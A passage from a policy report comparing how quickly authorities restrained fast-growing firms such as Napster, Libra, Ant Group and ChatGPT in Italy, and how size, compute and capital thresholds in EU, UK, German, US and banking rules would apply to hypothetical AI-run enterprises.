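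Juul had meanwhile shrunk, even though no lasting order against it was in place. Kekatos and Zahn, in *FDA orders Juul e-cigarettes and vaping products to be taken off* (2022), put its market share at 75% in 2018 and below 50% by 2021. Competitors had copied its design, and it had withdrawn its fruit flavours under public pressure. In January 2020 the FDA said it would act against most flavoured cartridges, but Juul no longer sold those flavours. The policy exempted disposable e-cigarettes, and many teenagers switched to them.

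### Napster

Shawn Fanning released Napster in June 1999. The program let people copy music files from one another's computers, and Napster's servers kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued six months after the launch, asking for up to $100,000 for each song copied. They relied on ordinary copyright law, so they did not have to persuade a regulator to act.

On 26 July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop the sharing of the record companies' music. An appeals court suspended the order two days later, just before it was due to take effect. Napster claimed about 20 million users at the time, and more than 50 million in February 2001, when the appeals court upheld most of Patel's reasoning. These figures count registered accounts, many probably idle, but Napster's user base appears to have more than doubled in the less than seven months that the order was suspended.

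A revised injunction took effect in March 2001 and required Napster to block the songs that the record companies listed. Napster's filters missed too many of them. Napster went offline in July 2001, 25 months after its launch, and never reopened the free service.

### Libra and Ant Group

Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency, on 18 June 2019. It had 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and planned to launch in the first half of 2020. On the same day, Maxine Waters, chair of the US House of Representatives' financial services committee, asked Facebook to stop work until Congress and regulators had examined the plan. Both houses of Congress held hearings within a month. In September the French finance minister said France could not allow Libra in Europe.

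Libra ended without any authority formally prohibiting it. It needed licences, and partners that held licences of their own. In October 2019 two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that taking part could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three left within days, and PayPal had already gone. The remaining members scaled back the project, renamed it Diem, and applied for a Swiss licence but later withdrew the application. They sold its assets in January 2022, after American regulators had made clear that it could not go ahead.

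Ant Group, by contrast, was enormous when the Chinese authorities intervened. It grew out of Alipay, a payment service that the online retailer Alibaba started in 2004. By 2020 Alipay had more than a billion annual users, and Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, with banks supplying nearly all the money. On 21 October 2020 China's securities regulator gave final approval for Ant's initial public offering of more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest in history.

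Three days later Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised the country's financial regulation in a public speech. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two executives. The authorities also published draft rules that would require online lenders to supply at least 30% of the money for loans they arranged jointly with banks. Ant supplied about 2%. On 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to start.

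Ant can count as one of the fastest cases or one of the slowest, because regulators restrained it one day after the summons but almost sixteen years after Alipay's launch. Ant lost the new capital it had been about to raise, but people could still pay and borrow through it.

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The president of the Garante issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the other commissioners ratified it on 8 April. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

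OpenAI's managers met the commissioners by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions. To have the suspension lifted, OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of April. For example, it had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and ask users for their age. The other two, a plan for proper age checks and a public information campaign, could follow in May. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, which was 29 days after the order.

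Italy's block on ChatGPT disrupted work at first but was easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a marked rise in the use of tools for avoiding the block. OpenAI still changed its product to get the order lifted. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, with securing concrete changes without relying on a fine.

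The Garante had less success after ChatGPT returned. It later found that OpenAI had never carried out the information campaign, one of the two conditions due after the service was allowed to reopen. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for this and several other violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That was $15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI would have earned that amount in about three days at its late 2023 revenue and in about ten hours at its August 2025 revenue.

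The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge to a fine imposed by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. In March 2025 it suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority then. The Garante had argued that it could keep jurisdiction over violations that were already complete by that date.

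### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Launch | First formal action | First binding restraint | Size at first action | Size at restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | January 1870 | April 1879, indictment | March 1892, evaded; May 1911, break-up | About 90% of US refining | About 64% in 1911 |
| Uber in New York | May 2011 | July 2015, proposed cap | August 2018, licence pause | 12,600 app vehicles | More than 80,000 |
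| Juul | June 2015 | April 2018, demand for documents | June 2022, suspended after one day | Between 9% and 77% of shop sales | Below 50% of the market in 2021 |
| Napster | June 1999 | December 1999, lawsuit | March 2001, injunction | No reliable figure | More than 50 million accounts |
| Libra | Announced June 2019 | July 2019, hearings in Congress | None; abandoned January 2022 | No users | No users |
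| Ant Group | 2004 (Alipay) | 2 November 2020, summons | 3 November 2020, share sale halted | More than 1 billion users | The same |
| ChatGPT in Italy | November 2022 | 30 March 2023, order | The same order | About 100 million users worldwide | The same |

Uber's app fleet is the only measure in the table that gives a clean growth multiple. By the time the effective restraint arrived, Standard Oil had lost market share and Juul was well below its peak. These declines give some support to the view that markets correct themselves, as TikTok's arrival did in the case against Meta. But Standard Oil and Juul had done the worst of their harm earlier. Standard Oil's rivals in Cleveland had sold out four decades before the break-up, and Juul's teenage customers had already become addicted.

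### What made the difference

Requiring permission helps an authority most when the firm has to wait for the answer before it can operate. Libra had to wait, and it was abandoned before it had any users. Juul also needed permission but could sell while it waited, so the FDA's delays did the company little harm. New York required licences for Uber's cars but had no cap on how many it would issue. Action could also be fast without a permission requirement, as it was against Napster and ChatGPT, neither of which needed permission to start.

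Clear rules made less difference than one might expect, and they seem to help mainly when someone has to convince a court. Copyright law mattered against Napster, and the GDPR had applied for almost five years when the Garante used it. But the rules that threatened Ant's lending business were one day old and still in draft, and Libra's opponents succeeded without a specific rule. The federal government took no action against Standard Oil for 16 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act.

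Only Napster faced an injured party that could sue immediately and had the money to do it. New York's taxi owners were also harmed, as the price of a medallion collapsed from a peak of over $1 million. Credit unions that had lent against medallions sued the city in 2015 and lost, because a medallion gave its owner no right to be protected from Uber's competition. An AI-run enterprise that took customers from its rivals would also harm them, but they would not necessarily have grounds to sue.

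In Italy and China, officials acted first and left any argument in court for later. This order matters because American judges can move very quickly when a firm asks them to lift a restraint. Appeals courts suspended the first Napster injunction within two days and the Juul order within one. Banking and aviation regulators can also act first, but how often other American agencies or plaintiffs can do so depends on the legal test for temporary orders.

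Users had most influence where elected politicians made the decision. Uber's customers helped defeat the cap in 2015, when the app fleet was less than a sixth of its later size. Judge Patel did not have to consider Napster's popularity. Libra had no users, and Ant's users kept their accounts. The Garante did take a popular service away, but it is an independent authority and the interruption lasted four weeks.

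The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is whether regulators could act without a court, though Napster is an exception, and New York and the FDA had this power but chose not to use it. The New York council took 37 months to get from the first proposal to the vote. The FDA did not insist on applications until 49 months after its rule took effect, more than twice the time it then spent reviewing Juul's. Shorter procedures would have saved little of this time, because most of it passed before the regulators decided to act.

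An AI-run enterprise selling bookkeeping or design work online would probably start out in Uber's position, with no general permission to obtain and a growing number of satisfied customers. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about 72-fold in the 37 months that New York took. It would grow nearly sixfold even in the 15 months between the lawsuit against Napster and the working injunction. Like Libra, though, it would depend on banks and payment companies that have licences to protect, and an authority might stop it sooner by warning them than by suing the enterprise.

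### Whether quick action lasted, and whether it was right

After Napster closed, its users kept copying music through services such as Kazaa and Grokster, which had no central index that a court could order them to clean up. The US Supreme Court did not rule against Grokster until June 2005. While regulators were blocking Libra, other private digital currencies tied to the dollar grew from a few billion dollars in 2019 to more than $100 billion by the time Diem sold its assets, and in 2025 Congress passed a law to license their issuers. Restraining one firm does little to stop others from copying its business model, and an AI-run enterprise might be easier to copy than Napster or Libra.

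The Rome judgment exposes a different weakness. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), object that the court denied the Italian authority jurisdiction without showing that the Irish one could punish conduct from before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and they fear that no authority can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no establishment in the EU, faces about a dozen parallel investigations there. If it got a subsidiary recognised as its EU establishment a month before the first fine, they argue, the court's reasoning would end every pending case.

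A single judge issued the judgment, and in June 2026 PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted that the Garante could still appeal. Authorities in other EU countries had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. An AI-run enterprise with no offices or staff to move could probably change its legal home more easily than OpenAI did, although the law requires a real establishment, not just a registered name.

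Ant's case is the most troubling of the quick interventions. The regulators had a reasonable concern, since Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. But they halted a share sale that one of them had approved thirteen days earlier, just after Ma had criticised them. In 2023 a share buyback valued Ant at about a quarter of what the 2020 sale would have. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much of the halt was prudence and how much was punishment, because no independent court examined the decision.

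Acting slowly sometimes gave regulators better evidence. The FDA authorised Juul's products in 2025 partly because a two-year study showed many adult smokers switching to them completely, and researchers could hardly have run such a study on a product that was never for sale. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the sales that made the study possible also led to a surge in teenage use. American paediatricians still opposed the decision, as Schering (2025) reports in *FDA authorization of Juul e-cigarettes ‘very concerning’ for addiction, AAP leader says*.

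## Size and user thresholds that impose duties in advance

New York's council and the FDA both had the power to restrain a fast-growing firm early, and both took years to decide to use it. A threshold written into law is meant to remove that decision. Legislators choose a quantity, such as users or revenue, and attach duties to every firm of a certain kind that exceeds it. The authority then only has to show that a firm exceeds the threshold, without having to define a market, prove market power or show harm, which is much of the work in an EU dominance case.

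The firm often does the counting itself and has to publish the result, so the authority needs less time to notice that it has crossed a threshold. Three other delays can still arise, and all three did with ChatGPT: counts cover a past period, officials may have to decide whether the law covers this kind of firm, and firms usually get some months to prepare.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million line

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services that transmit or store other people's content. All of them have some duties, but the strictest apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large" because they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months. OpenAI publishes a count only for ChatGPT's search feature.

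| Reporting period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Growth since previous report |
|---|---|---|
| To 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 times |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 times |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 times |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 times |

The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The first count above the threshold was public by 21 October 2025, the date of a social media post that Travel Tomorrow reproduced. That count was 2.7 times the threshold, so size was not in doubt, but it was still unclear whether a chatbot is a search engine.

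The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) think ChatGPT clearly fits this definition when it searches the web and summarises what it finds with links. Some websites block its crawler, but websites can block Google's too. They also argue that ChatGPT should count when it answers from its training alone, because people use it for the same purpose and the model has absorbed much of the internet. This argument is weaker because a model answering from its training does not search any website.

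The Act's structure causes two more difficulties. First, it sorts services into those that transmit, temporarily store or host content, but doesn't say where search engines belong. Lorente and Gardhouse would class them as hosts because they store users' queries. Second, the rule for counting a search engine's users refers to people who see indexed information, and ChatGPT searches the web for only about 46% of queries. Search is usually triggered automatically, so OpenAI could in principle lower its count by making ChatGPT search less often.

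The Commission took most of a year to resolve this. In February 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre) reported that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March. It was still deciding in late April, when OpenAI published its next user count (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. The strictest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI, at the turn of the year.

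The designation came ten months and ten days after the first published count above the threshold. The four months of preparation bring the total to a little over 14 months.

Even this leaves out the time before OpenAI published the count. If usage grew steadily between the two reports of 2025, the six-month average passed 45 million around mid-April, just after the period for which OpenAI reported 41.3 million. Measured from then, the delay is about 20 months: six until the next report, ten more until the designation and another four until the duties apply.

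Other firms came under the duties much faster after crossing the same threshold. The online retailer Shein declared 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later, according to the European Commission's (2025) report on *the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*. With the four months of preparation, the process took about six months. On 15 April 2024, Reuters reported in *Temu likely to face tougher online content rules as EU users soar* that Temu, another shopping site, had passed the threshold. The Commission designated it on 31 May, and its duties began at the end of September, according to Agence Europe's *Chinese online sales platform Temu falls foul of DSA*.

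The dispute over what kind of service ChatGPT is seems to account for about eight months of the delay in designating it, since nobody doubted that Shein and Temu ran online marketplaces. Nothing in the law forced the Commission to settle it sooner, as the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union sets deadlines for firms but none for the designation.

A firm that doubled every six months would grow about fivefold in 14 months and tenfold in 20. At its latest count, ChatGPT search had 4.1 times the threshold number of users. Its user base had doubled about every four months in 2025, but growth had since slowed so much that doubling would take more than two years. It already reached about two-fifths of the EU's population, so it had fewer people left to add.

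In its November 2025 report, the Commission judged both the threshold and the legal categories well calibrated. It noted that neither Temu nor Shein had offered a marketplace in the EU when the Act was adopted in 2022, and that the law had still applied to them early on. ChatGPT, on which a decision was still pending, fits this account less well. The Commission said that advances in generative AI might lead it to revisit its conclusion on the categories in a further evaluation due by November 2027.

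Whether the duties apply also depends on the type of business. Shein had sold its own goods in several EU countries before June 2023, but the Act covered it only once it let other traders sell through its site. An AI-run shop that sold only its own stock, or an AI-run accounting firm, could have 100 million European customers and never be subject to these duties.

### What the duties cost and how firms avoid them

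Designated firms must assess and reduce the risks their services create in areas such as illegal content, elections, public health and the safety of children. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of their advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The law does not limit how many users they may add. The duty most likely to slow a firm down is having to assess risks before releasing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this duty to apply often to AI companies, which update their models frequently.

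Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that these duties cost a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. Even the higher figure would be under 1% of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 run rate. The burden would be heavier for a service just above the threshold that earns little from each user. The list of designated services includes one run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, because the threshold is based on a service's reach, regardless of how harmful it is.

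The same essay notes that market concentration rose after the EU's general privacy law took effect, which may suggest that costly rules favour incumbents. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the privacy law applied to firms of every size. A high threshold spares small competitors, but it could still discourage them from growing past it or encourage them to count their users conservatively.

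The Commission relies on the firms' own user counts, and some services are close to the threshold. PPC Land (2026) lists Roblox, a games platform, at 46.6 million users and one pornography site at exactly 45 million. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses its designation.

Zalando, a fashion retailer, went to court to dispute the Commission's count of its users. The count was more than 83 million, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act*, but Zalando wanted to include only those who saw offers from outside sellers. The EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025, more than two years after the Commission made it.

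Economists call a cluster of firms just below a legal threshold "bunching". French firms take on a series of extra duties at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a sharp drop in the number of firms at exactly that size. Bunching should matter less for the firms that concern regulators most. A service with 40 million users that doubles every six months will pass 45 million within about a month. It would have to give up nearly all its growth to stay below that threshold, which few owners would do to avoid an audit.

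Enforcing the duties also takes time once they apply. According to PPC Land, the Commission opened proceedings against Temu five months after designating it and sent preliminary findings in July 2025. It fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026, two years after the designation, for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly. On the same timetable, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028.

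The earlier dispute could also reappear during enforcement. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, and that it is still unclear how far the duties cover conversations in which it never searches the web. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

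### The gatekeeper test in the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes stronger duties on firms that meet a stricter test. The Commission presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions.

1. Size. The firm has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It also has to offer the same service in at least three member states.

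2. Users. In the last financial year the service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

3. Duration. The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

The service must also belong to one of the Act's listed types, such as search engines, marketplaces and operating systems. A firm that meets the conditions has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the firm has another six months to comply.

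A new service that has enough users from the start of its first financial year would satisfy the third condition after 36 months. If the firm and the Commission used all the time allowed, notification would add two months, designation about two and compliance six, for a total of about 46 months. The firm could shorten this to about 44 months by notifying at once, or lengthen it by disputing the presumption with strong enough evidence, because the Commission can then open an investigation that it aims to finish in five months.

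The turnover threshold need not delay a young firm's designation, because a single year of high market value is enough, but the firm must still have three years of sufficient user numbers. Forty-six months is close to the shorter published average for an EU antitrust prohibition, and a firm that doubled every six months would grow about 200-fold in that time. The automatic route therefore saves little time against a new firm. It was much faster against the first gatekeepers because they had already been large for years when the law took effect.

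This test would be slow to impose duties on ChatGPT. If the Commission counted ChatGPT's users as OpenAI does now, 2025 would be the first qualifying year and 2027 the third, and the duties would begin towards the end of 2028. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched now that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine, though they call it a heavier test.

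The three-year condition exists because most bursts of fast growth soon fade, so a rule based on one good year would catch many firms that were about to slow down. But the condition also gives a firm that keeps growing three years in which to become hard to restrain.

The Act has a faster route for such firms. The Commission can open a market investigation into a firm that is below the thresholds, and can designate the firm if it will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future. The Commission aims to finish the investigation within 12 months, and the firm then has six months to comply, so the duties would apply about 18 months after the investigation opened. A firm that doubled in size every six months would grow eightfold in that time.

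The Commission can then impose only some of the normal duties, and only those needed to stop the firm from entrenching itself unfairly. For example, it can require the firm to let businesses offer lower prices elsewhere or let users take their data to a rival. The Commission also has to justify a prediction, which brings back some of the argument that a threshold was meant to avoid.

The Commission took less than eight months, in 2023 and 2024, to investigate Apple's iPadOS, which fell short of the user thresholds. But it had already designated Apple for other services, and iPadOS closely resembled one of them. A new kind of AI business would probably take longer to analyse.

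The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and did not need revision. It named AI and cloud computing as areas needing particular attention, and the Commission had asked the public separately about AI. The review counted seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, none of them a chatbot.

Some AI products may fit the Act's existing list of services. Its definition of a virtual assistant covers software that handles spoken or written requests and gives access to other services, which describes many AI agents. Adding a new type of service would take much longer. The Commission would have up to 18 months to investigate and report, and legislators would then have to amend the law. If they took as long as they did over the original Act, the change would take more than three years. The Commission would consider a firm's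 three years of user numbers only after that.

### Designation after an investigation in the UK and Germany

The UK uses a size threshold only to decide which firms are eligible for designation. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, looking at least five years ahead. It has nine months to decide, with a possible three-month extension.

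The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results. It excludes the Gemini assistant, but the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

British designation imposes few duties by itself. The CMA writes conduct requirements for each firm and has to consult on them first. It proposed its first requirements for Google search in January 2026, a year after it opened the investigation. The British route could still be much faster than the EU's automatic route for a new firm, because the firm does not have to spend three years above a threshold. But the CMA has to choose to open an investigation, and it can do so only if it has reason to think the firm may already be entrenched.

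Since January 2021, section 19a of the German competition act has allowed the Federal Cartel Office to declare that a firm has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The section sets no numerical threshold. The office considers the firm's financial strength, its access to data and how much other businesses depend on it, among other things. It can then prohibit particular practices, though this often requires a second proceeding.

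The first stage took seven months for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 and more than 21 months for Apple, which received its designation in April 2023. Appeals go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping one level of review, but the court did not reject Apple's appeal until March 2025.

An investigation suits an unfamiliar business better than a fixed list of categories does. The CMA can choose a digital activity that matches what a firm does, so it could examine a chatbot without first calling it a search engine. The EU's fixed list is faster when the category is obvious, as with Temu and Shein. But the Commission's process took ten months for ChatGPT, compared with the CMA's nine for Google, even though only the CMA had to assess market power.

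### Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

Laws on AI models can apply earlier than any of these, because their thresholds can be based on training, which happens before a product has users. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the total beforehand from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

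The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite the computing power used. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

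The number of training operations is an uncertain guide to risk. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it a few years ago. Models also give better answers if they compute for longer after receiving a question, and the count excludes that computation. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it would have to keep doing so.

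California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state summaries of risk assessments, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

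The revenue test exempts small laboratories, but it uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer can far exceed the threshold before the main duties begin. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles every six months and comes to just over $500 million in one year. When the duties begin in January, its annualised revenue is already about $920 million. If it had just missed the threshold, the duties would begin a year later, when its annualised revenue would be about $3.7 billion. For a developer whose revenue doubles every three months, the two figures are $1.5 billion and $24 billion. Testing revenue every quarter would remove most of this delay but require more paperwork.

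New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to be close to SB 53. It uses the same $500 million threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is due to apply from January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this prohibition, the part most likely to delay a product.

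All three laws regulate the companies that develop models. An AI-run enterprise that rented a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training its own would normally have none of these duties, however large it became. The duties would affect it only indirectly, if its supplier had to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Whether any of the duties slow growth

| Law | What it measures | Time until duties apply | What follows | Direct limit on growth |
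|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | About 6 months for Shein and 14 for ChatGPT, from the published count | Risk assessment and reduction, audits, data access | None |
| EU Digital Markets Act, automatic route | Turnover or market value, and three years of users | Up to 46 months from the start of the first qualifying year | Rules on how the firm treats rivals, businesses and users | None at first; a temporary ban on acquisitions is possible after repeated violations |
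| EU Digital Markets Act, early route | Likely future entrenchment | About 18 months from the start of an investigation | A selection of the same rules | None at first, as above |
| UK strategic market status | Turnover, then market power | 9 to 12 months to designation, then consultation | Requirements written for the firm | None automatic |
| German section 19a | Significance across markets, with no fixed number | 7 months (Alphabet) to 21 (Apple) for designation, then a prohibition | Bans on particular practices | None automatic |
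| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Notification within two weeks | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Only if the Commission restricts or withdraws the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 training operations, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The following calendar year for the revenue test | Mostly disclosure | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | From January 2027 | Mostly disclosure | None |

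None of these thresholds stops a firm that crosses it from growing. The Digital Markets Act comes closest. Its rules make it easier for customers to leave a gatekeeper and for rivals to connect to its services. This should slow growth that comes from locking customers in, but it does little to slow a firm that is better or cheaper. For systematic violations, the Commission can order structural changes or prohibit acquisitions for a limited period. But the Act presumes that violations are systematic only after three decisions against the firm within eight years, each of which requires its own proceedings.

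Disclosure can still speed up enforcement indirectly, because an authority that already has a firm's audits and risk assessments could start a later case with much of the evidence. It is not yet clear how much time this saves. The Temu case took two years even though the Commission had the company's own risk assessment, and the main question was whether that assessment was good enough.

A threshold for AI-run enterprises would have to cover services in general, since a bookkeeping or design business is neither a platform nor a model developer. Its level would depend on how long duties take to apply after a firm crosses it. Suppose legislators wanted duties in force by the time a firm's revenue reached $10 billion, and the firm doubled every six months. With Shein's six-month delay, they could set the threshold at $5 billion. With ChatGPT's 14 months it would have to be about $1.9 billion,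 and with the gatekeeper test's 46 months about $50 million. A $50 million threshold would cover thousands of harmless firms, so legislators could reasonably require little more than registration and regular reports.

An AI-run enterprise could also stay below such a threshold more easily than a human-run firm could. Splitting a company in two normally means duplicating its managers, but an AI-run enterprise could copy its AI managers at little cost and operate as many small businesses. The Digital Markets Act addresses part of this by counting all businesses under common control as one and forbidding a firm to split its services to stay below the thresholds. But if a hundred people each owned a business run by a copy of the same AI manager, nobody would control them all in the legal sense. An authority would count a hundred small firms, even if they set the same prices and chose the same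 suppliers.

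## Automatic triggers and emergency powers in banking, securities and aviation

Authorities in some older regulated industries act much faster than the EU's platform laws allow. American stock exchanges halt trading within moments of prices falling by a set amount. The US aviation regulator grounded a type of Boeing aircraft the day after an accident, and bank regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank less than two days after it revealed a large loss.

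These authorities use both automatic triggers and emergency powers. An automatic trigger takes effect when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, leaving little for anyone to decide. An emergency power lets an official act at once, but the official still has to choose to use it.

### Prompt corrective action

A 1991 US law imposes automatic restrictions on weak banks. Bank failures in the 1980s had cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Lenient regulators contributed to these losses. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" that would require them to act.

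Prompt corrective action, the system that Congress created, sorts banks by their capital. Capital is roughly the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's total assets and with its risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for less than a business loan. A bank that misses the minimum for any one of several ratios drops to a lower category. The table shows two of the ratios, taken from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks.

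| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Core capital to total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Some limits on how the bank attracts deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, a freeze on growth, and a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
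| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Also one or more of: a forced share sale or merger, dismissal of managers, an order to shrink |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Normally a receiver within 90 days |

The freeze on growth is unusual in company law. Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalised bank may not let its average assets in one quarter exceed those of the quarter before. It also needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business. The freeze lasts until the regulator accepts the bank's plan, generally within 60 days of receiving it, and later growth has to fit the plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply, and is liable for up to 5% of the bank's assets.

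Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the lowest level on the scale, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. The regulator can choose another course, but only with the FDIC's agreement and a written explanation, and the decision lapses after another 90 days. If the bank is still at that level about a year later, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. Officials therefore have to justify waiting, which New York's council and the FDA never had to do with Uber and Juul.

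Individual orders are fast too. The FDIC usually gives a bank at least 14 days to respond to a proposed order, but it can skip the notice if necessary. When it does, the bank has 14 days to appeal and the FDIC has 60 days to consider the appeal. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

### Why the triggers fired late

More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about the same as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

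The GAO explained that capital is a late signal because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear well before they reduce a bank's capital. By the time the ratio falls, the bank may be beyond saving. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for an average of over a year. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or reached a trigger.

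These comparisons cover only banks that failed. Regulators told the GAO that the system also encourages banks to raise capital, and a bank that survived by doing so would not appear in the figures. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the system appropriately, and cited the limits of relying on capital and the sudden economic decline.

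The GAO tested other measures and found that asset quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) helped predict failure. An opinion article by Kupiec, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, cites a study of an earlier trigger that took bad loans into account. Closing banks within 90 days of that trigger would have cut the fund's losses by more than 25%. Regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013, but by June 2015 they had not added a trigger based on any other measure.

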